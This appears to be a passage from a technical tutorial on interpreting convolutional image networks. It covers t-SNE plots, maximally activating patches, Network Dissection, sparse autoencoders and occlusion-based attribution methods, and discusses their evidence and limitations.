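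Such data can be ordinary. If each image has an extra activation that is 7.07 for that image and 0 for all others, every squared distance between images increases by the same amount, about 100. Independent noise spread over thousands of activations has nearly the same effect. A t-SNE plot may therefore look equally tidy whether a layer's activations mostly reflect the category or details specific to each photograph.

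Bergam and colleagues also altered real measurements of 2,638 blood cells to make the clusters much weaker, but the plot was almost indistinguishable from the original. The order of each cell's neighbours was unchanged, so the plot is misleading about how separate the groups are, but not about which cells are closest to each other.

In high dimensions, the centre of a cloud of points is nearer to almost every point than the points are to one another, so an image placed there becomes a neighbour of nearly all the others. Adding one such point to two clusters destroyed the clusters in the t-SNE plot. t-SNE also cannot draw one point much further out than all the rest, and in practice Bergam and colleagues found that it absorbed distant outliers into ordinary clusters. A researcher looking for images that a network represents unusually should therefore search the full feature vectors rather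 than the plot.

### The dispute over whether to use them

The sharpest argument about these plots is in single-cell genomics, where researchers use them heavily to study gene activity. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reduction to two dimensions. It used the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. For t-SNE and UMAP, the average distance was consistently above 0.7. A distance of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same. These figures don't carry over to convolutional features, although the algorithms are the same.

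Some distortion is unavoidable. Chari and Pachter cite a result that a linear projection needs at least 1,842 dimensions to keep all distances among 10,000 cells within 20% of their original values. They wrote a program that fits the cells into any chosen outline, including an elephant. The elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that t-SNE and UMAP plots are counterproductive even for exploring data.

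In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. When they examined neighbours instead, a cell's ten nearest neighbours predicted its type with over 90% accuracy in the t-SNE and UMAP plots, against less than 62% in the elephant and PCA plots. Every plot kept fewer than 40% of the original neighbours, so most of the new neighbours in the t-SNE and UMAP plots must have been cells of the same type.

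The reply succeeds against the elephant comparison. An outline that mixes up the cell types is clearly worse than a plot that separates them, and Lause and colleagues got the same result on simulated data with known types, so it did not depend on labels derived from clustering. Their case is weaker on how distinct the types are. They found much higher silhouette scores in the plots than in the original data and suggested that the original distances are the less useful guide, because distances in high dimensions tend to become uninformative. But the plots may instead exaggerate the separation, since the theorem by Bergam and colleagues shows that t-SNE can produce the same strong separation from barely separated data.

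Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should base further measurements on them. They disagree about whether a plot is a good place to start. Lause and colleagues would use one to form hypotheses and then test these on the full data. Chari and Pachter expect people to adjust the settings until the picture matches what they already believe. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a survey of biology, chemistry, physics and business, gives some support to that worry. It found that researchers often use such plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore, in ways that may lead to bias.

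### Checks on the full vectors

The most direct check on a plot is neighbour preservation, which measures how many of each image's nearest neighbours in the full feature space are still among its nearest neighbours in the plot. The average over all images can hide regions where few neighbours are preserved, so it helps to show the distortion at each point, as Karpathy's coloured borders do. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) presents a software package for doing this.

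With labelled images, one can also compare how well neighbours predict the label before and after the reduction. Van der Maaten and Hinton did this for a version of t-SNE that used all 60,000 digits to place 6,000 of them. Labelling each digit by its nearest neighbour gave an error of 5.75% with the original pixels and 5.13% with the two plotted coordinates, so the digits were slightly easier to tell apart in the plot by this rule.

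A classifier can be trained on the full feature vectors, without using the plot. A linear classifier computes one weighted sum of the activations per category, much as AlexNet's final layer does, so it tests whether that kind of layer could use the distinction. Its accuracy needs to be measured on separate test images. With 4,096 activations, a linear rule can split 4,097 images into any two groups, except in special cases, so even perfect accuracy on the training images may not show that the features capture the distinction.

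Donahue and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, with 30 training images per category. The best classifier used layer 6 and reached 86.9% accuracy on the remaining images, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier system. With the same type of classifier and no extra regularisation, accuracy was 77.1% for layer 5 and 84.8% for layer 6. These figures, which don't depend on perplexity or random starting positions, support the claim that later layers make object categories easier to separate.

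Donahue and colleagues tested no layer below the fifth, so their classifier results don't extend to the first pooling layer. The only evidence for that layer is the lack of clusters in its t-SNE plot. t-SNE uses distances that count every activation equally, so a category that depends on a few activations among thousands could be invisible in the plot but still easy for a linear classifier to find.

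## Maximally activating patches: what excites a single unit

To find out what a single unit responds to, a researcher can search a large collection for the images that activate it most strongly and crop out the parts responsible. These crops are the unit's maximally activating patches. If nearly all of them show dog faces, the unit probably responds to something about dog faces. Nearest neighbours and scatter plots don't show what individual units respond to, because they compare whole feature vectors.

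### How to find the patches

For a channel in a convolutional layer, the search has four steps:

1. Run every image in the collection through the network. For each image, record the channel's largest activation and its position in the grid.
2. Sort the images by that activation and keep the top k.
3. For each of these images, work out the receptive field of the neuron at the recorded position.
4. Crop the receptive field out of the image and show the k crops side by side.

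The third step is arithmetic. In AlexNet's fifth layer, each channel is a 13 × 13 grid, neighbouring neurons are 16 pixels apart in the input image, and each receptive field is 163 pixels wide. Suppose the largest activation is in the tenth column. The seventh column is the middle of the grid, at about pixel 112, so the tenth is centred at 112 + 3 × 16 = 160. Its receptive field extends 81 pixels to either side, from pixel 79 to pixel 241, and the program ends the crop at the edge of the image.

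Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, ranked regions instead of whole images. They used a single unit as an object detector and computed its activation on about 10 million rectangular regions that another program had proposed as likely to contain objects. Where regions overlapped too much, they kept only the one with the highest activation, since otherwise the top 16 could be near-copies of one crop. They did not average the crops, because an average would hide the different patterns that excite the same unit.

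Many of the pixels in a receptive field may have little effect on the neuron. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the part that matters. They trained one copy of AlexNet's design on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, and compared it with another copy trained on ImageNet. For each unit's top images, they covered an 11 × 11 patch at about 5,000 positions in turn and recorded how much the activation changed. They then centred the resulting maps on the unit's position and averaged them. The scene network gave these results:

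| Layer | Receptive field by arithmetic (pixels across) | Average measured size (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, after pooling | 19 | 17.8 |
| 2, after pooling | 67 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 99 | 52.1 |
| 4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| 5, after pooling | 195 | 72.0 |

A 72-pixel square has about 14% of the area of a 195-pixel one. Most of a full-sized crop from the fifth layer may therefore be irrelevant to the unit, and a viewer who assumes the unit responds to the most obvious object may be wrong.

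### What the patches show in each layer

Zeiler and Fergus took a random selection of channels in their modified AlexNet and displayed the nine patches from validation images that activated each channel most strongly. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in the third layer responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to printed text. Fourth-layer patches were more class-specific and included dog faces and birds' legs, while fifth-layer patches showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

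In one fifth-layer channel, the nine patches seemed to have little in common. Zeiler and Fergus also projected each activation back to pixels, using a method covered later with those that combine activations and gradients. The projections showed the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it. The patches shared this visible grass, but a person would not look at it first.

Girshick and colleagues found a similar variety in the fifth layer of a network they had further trained to detect objects. Among the units they displayed, one responded to people, one to text, one to red blobs, one to shiny reflections, and another to both dog faces and arrays of dots. They picked these units as a representative sample, so we can't use the display to estimate how common each type is.

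Zhou and colleagues showed online workers the top 60 images for each unit, masked to leave only the regions that excited it. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and put the theme into one of six groups ranging from simple colours to whole scenes. Each set included three images that did not belong, to check that the workers were paying attention. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the images. The early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes.

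The scene network had more object detectors than the ImageNet network, although nobody had given it object labels. Its last convolutional layer had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a different type of lamp. Zhou and colleagues considered whether objects had more units because they were common or because they helped identify scenes. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a labelled collection of scenes, and at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the most informative object. This suggests that training favours features that help with the task over merely common ones. However, 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects, so the network may also recognise scenes by texture or by parts of objects.

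*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also found object detectors in a deeper, 16-layer network trained on scenes. The 512 units of the network's last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

### One top image, several explanations

The two-pixel network shows why a theme that fits the top images may still be wrong. Suppose that the image in a collection that most activates the neuron h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) is (0.9, 0), which has a bright left pixel and a dark right one. Someone who had not seen the formula could conclude that h2 detects a bright left pixel, a dark right pixel or the difference between them. The table compares the actual activation with the values expected under the first two explanations, which are wrong.

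| Image | Activation of h2 | If h2 detected a bright left pixel (x1) | If h2 detected a dark right pixel (1 − x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| (0.85, 0.05) | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| (0.9, 0.8), image A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The runner-up, (0.85, 0.05), doesn't help, because it also has a bright left pixel and a dark right one. Image A rules out the bright left pixel and (0.1, 0) rules out the dark right one, but both images rank near the bottom, so a display of top images would omit them. The same problem arises with photographs. If dog faces in the collection nearly always have two dark eyes above a dark nose, the top patches cannot show whether a unit responds to dogs or to three dark spots.

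### The dispute over single units

Naming units one by one makes sense only if single units are a natural way to divide up what a layer represents. We can instead use a direction, which is a weighted sum of all the layer's activations. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. In the two-pixel network, the direction with weights (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 h1 + 0.8 h2, which is 0.50 for image A and 0.72 for (0.9, 0). A program can rank images by this number as easily as by h1 or h2.

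Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ranked images by the activation of single units and then by activation along random directions. They used AlexNet and networks trained on handwritten digits, with images not seen in training. The top images for a random direction seemed to share a theme as often as those for a unit. For example, the top images for one random direction in the digit network were digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole. If so, a catalogue of units is arbitrary, because any other set of directions would be just as good.

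The evidence for this was weak. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows of images by eye and did not score them, and a person who looks for a common theme in ten photographs will often find one.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. Their method then tests each unit against each concept:

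1. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
2. Enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image, and mark the region above the threshold.
3. Compare the marked region with the labelled one by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, each summed over the images.
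4. Call the unit a detector for the concept with the highest IoU, provided it exceeds 0.04.

If a unit marks 100 pixels and the label "lamp" covers 150, with 50 pixels in both, the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. The 0.04 threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not which networks had more of them.

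They then tested the claim about random directions on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They rotated the layer's 256 activations, replacing them with their components along 256 random directions at right angles to each other. A rotation loses no information. In the two-pixel network, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces h1 and h2 with r1 = (h1 + h2)/√2 and r2 = (h2 − h1)/√2, and the score becomes S = (4 r1 − 2 r2)/√2. For image A, r1 is 0.57 and r2 is −0.42, and the score is still 2.2. If single units were no better than random directions, the rotated layer should match about as many concepts as the original. It matched 80% fewer, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

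This is good evidence that units in that layer are better aligned with labelled concepts than random directions are, but it only partly answers Szegedy and colleagues. Some random directions still matched a concept, so we would expect a few coherent rows of images under either view. The test also covers only concepts in Broden, and the networks that Szegedy and colleagues studied were trained on digits and ImageNet objects, not scenes. Above all, it compares units only with random directions, so carefully chosen directions might still align better with concepts than units do.

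The alignment also depends on how the network is trained. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, substantially reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its activations as it learns. Networks trained to add colour to grey photographs developed almost no colour detectors, which fits the earlier finding that units reflect what the task requires.

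The automatic labels are less reliable than human ones, partly because a unit scores badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 top images at a time for units whose meaning people had already agreed on. In the fifth layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels still show the pattern Zeiler and Fergus saw. In a longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report that 55 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer represented colours or textures, while 114 of the 194 in the fifth represented objects.

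### Units with several meanings

The unit that responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots is what researchers now call a polysemantic neuron. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that can involve several neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features. Feature P produces the activations (1, 0), Q produces (0, 1) and R produces (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both P and R, so no single feature describes it. P excites it more strongly, so the images that activate it most may all show P, which would hide its response to R.

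A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover the features. It approximates a feature vector x as

x ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m,

where b is a constant vector, each d_i is the direction of a feature and each f_i is the strength of that feature in the image. The number of features m is usually several times the number of neurons. A common form of training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty, λ(f_1 + … + f_m), which pushes most of the strengths to zero. In the example, the activations (0.7, 0.7) could come from P and Q together, each with strength 0.7, or from R alone with strength 1. The penalty is 1.4λ for P and Q and only λ for R, so the autoencoder settles on R. It can also get this wrong. An image that really contains both P and Q at full strength has the activations (1, 1), and the autoencoder would again choose R, because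 1.43λ is less than 2λ. The method therefore works best when features seldom occur together.

Like t-SNE, this is an activation method, because the original network only runs forward. The researcher can then look at the top images for each feature instead of each neuron.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers of InceptionV1, a much-studied convolutional network from 2014. Earlier researchers had found neurons in it that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations had no matching neuron. Using the autoencoders, Gorton found features that respond to curves at several of the missing orientations. The evidence includes the features' responses to artificial curves of many orientations and radii, as well as the images that activate each feature most.

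Another neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and one feature that still responded to both curves. When Gorton trained more autoencoders with a larger penalty, the double feature weakened and the single ones strengthened. This suggests that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder rather than something the network represents.

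Gorton's work could reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Some directions may be much more meaningful than random ones, as the rotation test implies, even if not all of them align with single units. But Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and doesn't measure how typical the examples are. Some of the autoencoders also covered only one of the parallel branches in the network's layers, and later experiments showed that many features are spread over several branches.

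Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the work to five later layers, training on whole layers. Sparse autoencoders often have many features that hardly ever activate. To reduce this problem, Bozoukov kept the 32 strongest features for each feature vector instead of using a penalty, and used the same weights for encoding and decoding. The resulting features included animals facing left or right, animals on one side of the picture and, in later layers, particular species. UMAP draws the features of two neighbouring layers in similar rings, which Bozoukov takes as evidence that the features are related. UMAP can distort the arrangement of points, so this is weaker evidence than the paper's other test, in which Bozoukov removes a feature in one layer and looks for the effect in the next.

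Top images show what excites a feature but not how the network uses it. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and found a feature whose top images showed towers, in photographs of both churches and petrol pumps. Flovik then shrank the final layer's weights on the activations that made up this feature. Accuracy fell on petrol pumps but hardly changed on churches, presumably because the network can also recognise a church by other features, such as stained glass. With a more varied collection of 100 classes, more features were shared between classes.

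### What the top of the ranking leaves out

Nine patches are a tiny sample of a channel's behaviour. A fifth-layer channel in AlexNet has 169 neurons, so 50,000 validation images produce 8.45 million activations, of which the nine patches are about one in a million. Gorton therefore divided the range from zero to the highest activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images at random from each. This method will reveal a unit that responds most strongly to dog faces but moderately to car wheels. Bozoukov also used examples from a range of activation levels.

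The patches also depend on which images are searched. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues compared the scene and ImageNet networks using a mix of about 100,000 photographs of objects and 108,000 of scenes. For each layer, they found the 100 images with the highest average activation. In the last hidden layer, object photographs made up 78% of these images for the ImageNet network and 24% for the scene network. Searching only the object photographs would therefore have missed most of the scene network's top 100 images for that layer.

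Someone with control of the network can even choose what the patches show. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) trained AlexNet further to push the activations of each channel's ten top images towards zero and to keep the network's outputs unchanged. They did this for all 256 channels of the fifth layer at once. In the channels they display, other images, usually of different kinds of object, replaced all the original top images. The network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2%.

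The rest of each channel's ranking changed much less. Nanfack and colleagues compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.53, meaning that about 77% of image pairs kept their order. They also found little sign that the old behaviour had moved to another channel. The first two layers were harder to alter, perhaps because every later layer depends on the edges and colours they detect.

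In another attack they made goldfish photographs appear among the top ten images for many fifth-layer channels, and in some channels goldfish took all ten places. About 83% of pairs kept their order. A viewer would conclude that such a channel detects goldfish, although most of its behaviour was unchanged.

This could help a company hide a biased model from a regulator. Nanfack and colleagues took 200 neurons that responded to people and retrained the network so that their top images had a more even balance of men and women. The network remained almost as biased. For baseball players, the gap between men and women in how often it gave the right label fell only from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points.

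These attacks show that two networks can give nearly the same answers while having entirely different top images. The attacks were deliberate, so they don't show that ordinary training produces misleading patches. Nanfack and colleagues also produced synthetic images for the same channels by gradient ascent, and these barely changed. In one channel, the synthetic image still suggested cats even though most of the top photographs were of goldfish. But the attacks didn't target the synthetic images, so this doesn't show that such images would be harder to manipulate.

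## Occlusion: covering parts of an image and watching the response

Maximally activating patches show what strongly activates a unit across a collection of images, while occlusion directly tests which parts of a particular photograph the network's answer depends on. A program covers part of the photograph, runs the altered image through the network, and records how far the response falls. If covering a dog's face lowers the "dog" score a lot and covering the lawn hardly changes it, the score depends more on the face, at least for that kind of covering.

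### The sliding patch

The basic method has four steps:

1. Run the original image x through the network and record the response R(x), which can be a class score, a class probability or the activation of a unit.
2. Place a square patch in one corner and replace the pixels beneath it with a fill, such as a uniform grey.
3. Run the altered image through the network and record the drop in the response.
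4. Move the patch by a fixed step and repeat until it has covered the whole image. The drops, drawn at the patch positions, form the occlusion map.

For a patch at position p, the drop is

D(p) = R(x) − R((1 − m_p) ⊙ x + m_p ⊙ f),

where m_p is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, f is the fill, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A negative drop means that covering the region raised the response.

The amount of computation depends mainly on how far the patch moves at each step. A 32-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions in each direction, so the map needs 625 forward passes, plus one for the original image. With a 4-pixel step, the map would need 2,401 passes, plus the one for the original.

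### Dogs, balls and wheels

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to find out whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square over test images and recorded the most probable label and the probability of the correct class. They also recorded the total activation of the fifth-layer channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered image.

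In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest channel responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced the channel's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the square covered the face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability fell most when the square covered a wheel. In a third photograph, which contained several objects, the strongest channel responded to faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on a dog.

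The car and the third photograph show that the most active channel can be a poor guide to what determines the network's answer, because later layers combine many channels. Zeiler and Fergus also concluded that the network really locates objects. Three examples are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the probabilities they tracked also depend on the other classes.

Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network responds consistently to the same part of different dogs. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and subtracted the covered image's feature vector from the original's. For each pair of dogs, they compared the signs of these changes, entry by entry. If the signs are (+, 0, −, 0) for one dog and (+, 0, 0, 0) for another, the signs differ in one entry out of four, a mismatch of 0.25.

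| Covered part | Mismatch in layer 5 | Mismatch in layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Left eye | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Nose | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Random parts of the dog | 0.107 | 0.073 |

In layer 5, covering an eye or the nose changed the features more consistently than covering random parts did, although the training data had no labels for eyes or noses. The difference nearly disappeared in layer 7, perhaps because the upper layers have to distinguish breeds. However, the comparison used only five photographs, and layer 5 features still contain information about position. If the eyes were in similar places in all five photographs and the random patches were not, position could explain some of the difference.

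### The fill can reverse the ranking

The method doesn't specify what should replace the covered pixels. In the two-pixel network, image B = (0.6, 0.9) scores 1.5 before any pixel is covered, and the choice of replacement determines which of its pixels looks more important.

| Fill | Score with left pixel covered | Drop | Score with right pixel covered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
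| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| White (1) | 2.8 | −1.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The left pixel matters more with black fill, but the right pixel matters more with grey. This is partly because grey fill barely changes the left pixel, moving it only from 0.6 to 0.5. Covering either pixel with black switches off h1, which accounts for the whole original score. But covering the right pixel also leaves a bright pixel next to a dark one, a pattern that was not in the image. This switches on h2 and adds 0.6 to the score, so the right pixel appears to matter less.

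Real networks are similarly sensitive to the edges of a patch. Grün and colleagues found in experiments that the patch's colour affected which features appeared important. Zhou and colleagues had filled their patches with random pixel values, which makes the patch itself less likely to look like a feature. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a related problem. A network may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon.

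A network's response to partly covered images may not be a good guide to how it handles ordinary ones, because it had no similar images in training. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, give an example with a photograph of a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey patch reduced the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out random pieces of the background, with the car still visible, reduced it to 0.003. The second drop was probably larger because the heavily masked picture no longer resembled a photograph, rather than because the background matters more than the car.

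A fill can also remove too little. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the entire bird in each of 1,000 photographs and tested whether a network could still name the species. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the originals, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it greyed out and 4.4% with it replaced by random noise. A grey bird-shaped hole still has the outline of a bird, and a blurred bird also keeps its rough colours.

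The size of the patch also matters. A patch much smaller than the object may leave enough of it visible for the network to recognise, so every drop is small. A much larger patch covers both the object and its surroundings, so the map cannot separate them. Published sizes vary widely. Agarwal and Nguyen used a 29-pixel patch and Petsiuk and colleagues used a 64-pixel one, both on 224-pixel images.

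### Evidence that overlaps or works together

Even with a perfect fill, covering one region at a time can mislead when the effect of one region depends on another. Suppose a score equals the larger of two pixel values, as in a max-pooling step, and the image is (0.8, 0.8). Covering either pixel with black leaves the score at 0.8, so neither pixel seems to matter, but covering both reduces the score to zero. Similarly, a photograph of two dogs may produce an almost blank occlusion map because either dog is enough for the label.

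The opposite happens when the network's response requires several parts together. For image A = (0.9, 0.8), which has a score of 2.2, black fill gives drops of 2.2 for the left pixel and 1.3 for the right. They add up to 3.5, more than the whole score. Because h1 activates only when both pixels are present, covering either one removes h1's entire contribution of 2.1, so that contribution is included in both drops. The drop for the right pixel is smaller because covering it also raises h2 from 0.1 to 0.9. An occlusion map therefore doesn't divide the score among the regions, and we can't add the drops for a dog's eyes and nose to find the importance of its face.

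### Random masks

RISE, the method Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, covers many regions at once in random combinations. For each mask, a program starts with a 7 × 7 grid and keeps or removes each cell with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount, and multiplies the image by it. The enlargement avoids sharp edges, and using only 49 cells keeps the number of possible masks manageable. With N masks M_1, …, M_N, the importance of pixel u is

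I(u) = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σ_i P_c(x ⊙ M_i) M_i(u),

where P_c is the probability of the class and E[M] is the average mask value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing, this is simply the average prediction over all the masks that leave the pixel visible.

Covering random combinations of regions helps when evidence is redundant. In the example where the score is the larger of two pixel values, the four possible masks give scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The average score is 0.8 over the masks that keep a given pixel and 0.6 over all masks, so both pixels now show some importance.

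They don't solve the fill problem, however. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that multiplying a preprocessed image by a mask fills the gaps with whatever colour the preprocessing turns into zero, often the average colour of the training images. If we average scores instead of probabilities for image B, the left and right pixels get values of 1.05 and 0.75 with black fill, and 0.95 and 1.35 with grey fill. The ranking reverses, as it did for the single patch.

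Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to examine mistakes. One network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep. They suggest that the training images contained few black sheep. In a photograph of two birds, the network gave "person" a probability of 39%, and most of the evidence came from the bird on the left.

RISE's maps also did better than sliding-patch maps when Petsiuk and colleagues graded them by deleting pixels in order of importance. But RISE used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, while their sliding patch had only 441 positions, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation. Even with that many masks, some of RISE's maps were noisy, especially for objects of varying sizes.

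RISE is still useful as a control because it needs only the network's output and works the same way on any network design. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it, again with 4,000 masks, to help separate differences between networks from differences between explanation methods.

### Optimised masks

Instead of averaging over random masks, a program can search for the most informative one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class probability. Let m_u be 1 where pixel u stays as it is and 0 where the program fully removes it, usually by blurring. They minimise

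λ Σ_u (1 − m_u) + P_c(m),

where P_c(m) is the class probability for the altered image and λ sets the price of removing more pixels. They call this the deletion game. The preservation game instead looks for the smallest region that keeps the probability high when the program removes everything else.

The deletion and preservation games can produce different masks for the same image. If either of two dogs is enough for the label, the deletion mask has to cover both, while the preservation mask needs to keep only one. If the network needs two parts together, the deletion mask needs to cover only one of them, while the preservation mask has to keep both.

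Fong and Vedaldi optimize the mask with 300 steps of gradient descent, each of which requires a backward pass. Judged by its use of backward passes, their method is a gradient method, unlike the sliding patch and RISE, but it still measures the response to large changes in the image.

The search can exploit quirks of the network. One mask had fine swirls along the rim of a cup. Another added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of removing the pole that the network was supposed to recognise. These masks lowered the probabilities without showing what the network normally uses. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi optimise a coarse 28 × 28 mask, penalise abrupt changes in it, and shift the image slightly at random during the search.

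With these precautions, the masks suggested explanations that a person could check by hand. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon but not the jar of sauce. Covering each by hand confirmed that the spoon had the greater effect. Fong and Vedaldi looked through some of the training images, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars. They also compared mask values at labelled eyes and feet in 3,558 animal photographs, and eyes were more important on average in all 76 classes.

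The remaining difficulty is the choice of λ. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the class response, the size of the mask and its smoothness have no common unit, so different weights give different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. They fix the area instead. For each area a, from 5% to 80% of the image, they find the smooth mask m_a that gives the highest class score when the rest of the image is blurred. The extremal perturbation is the mask with the smallest area, a*, that still reaches the original score:

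a* = min{a : S(m_a) ≥ S(x)}.

In a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. This kind of result is easier to interpret than a heatmap because it is a definite claim that this much of the image is enough and anything smaller is not. The search could miss a smaller area that is also enough, so the second part of the claim is less certain. That part also applies only to smooth masks and blurred surroundings.

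Fong and colleagues also report that, for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards a*. They conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. But each mask is the best one found for its size, so the result doesn't show that uncovering an arbitrary region will raise the score.

The same procedure can cover channels instead of pixels. For one image, keeping 25 of the 528 channels in a layer of InceptionV1 was enough to preserve the class score. Occlusion can thus identify the channels that matter for a particular answer.

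### Plausible fills

Another way to address the fill problem is to replace the covered region with plausible content. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) use an inpainter, a network that generates missing parts of an image from the visible parts. The ideal method would average the prediction over every plausible fill, weighted by its probability. Sampling from the inpainter approximates this average.

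Chang and colleagues compared three simple ways of filling the covered region (average colour, blur and random colours) with three inpainters, which use the surrounding pixels. Maps made with the best inpainter had the smallest share of their area outside the box people had drawn around the object. Chang and colleagues treat this share as a measure of artefacts, but a map that correctly showed a network relying on the background would also score badly.

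Agarwal and Nguyen used the same kind of inpainter to fill the ordinary sliding patch. In their bird test, inpainting reduced accuracy to 8.9%, which was lower than with blur or grey fill but higher than with noise. By this measure noise removed more evidence than inpainting, though the images looked much less natural. Some of the accuracy that remained after inpainting may be legitimate, since a background of open sea makes some species more likely than others.

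The three teams disagree about whether to delete or preserve. Fong and Vedaldi report better maps from deletion in their supplementary materials. They reason that there is always some evidence to remove, while the score of a difficult image may be hard to raise without artefacts. Chang and colleagues saw more artefacts with deletion, especially with average-colour fill. They suspect that it is too easy to lower one class's probability by raising any of the other 999. Agarwal and Nguyen returned to deletion because the inpainter could replace a bird with background, but put feathers and beaks in the scenery when filling in the background around a bird. The better choice seems to depend on the fill, so a result that holds for only one combination of fill and approach deserves little trust.

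Inpainting also changes what the map measures. The drop in probability now reflects what a region adds to the rest of the image, and it depends on a second network that makes errors of its own. When a patch covered part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car, and the probability fell less than with a grey patch. If an inpainter can always reconstruct a wheel from the rest of a car, the wheel will appear unimportant even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

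### Searching for the best set of regions

Recent methods return to using only forward passes and search for the best combination of regions. A greedy search divides the image into pieces, often 64, and starts with all of them hidden. It repeatedly reveals whichever piece raises the response most, until it has ranked them all. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that this takes about 4,080 forward passes per image for ResNet-101, a deep convolutional network. A faster variant called PhaseWin needs about 1,750.

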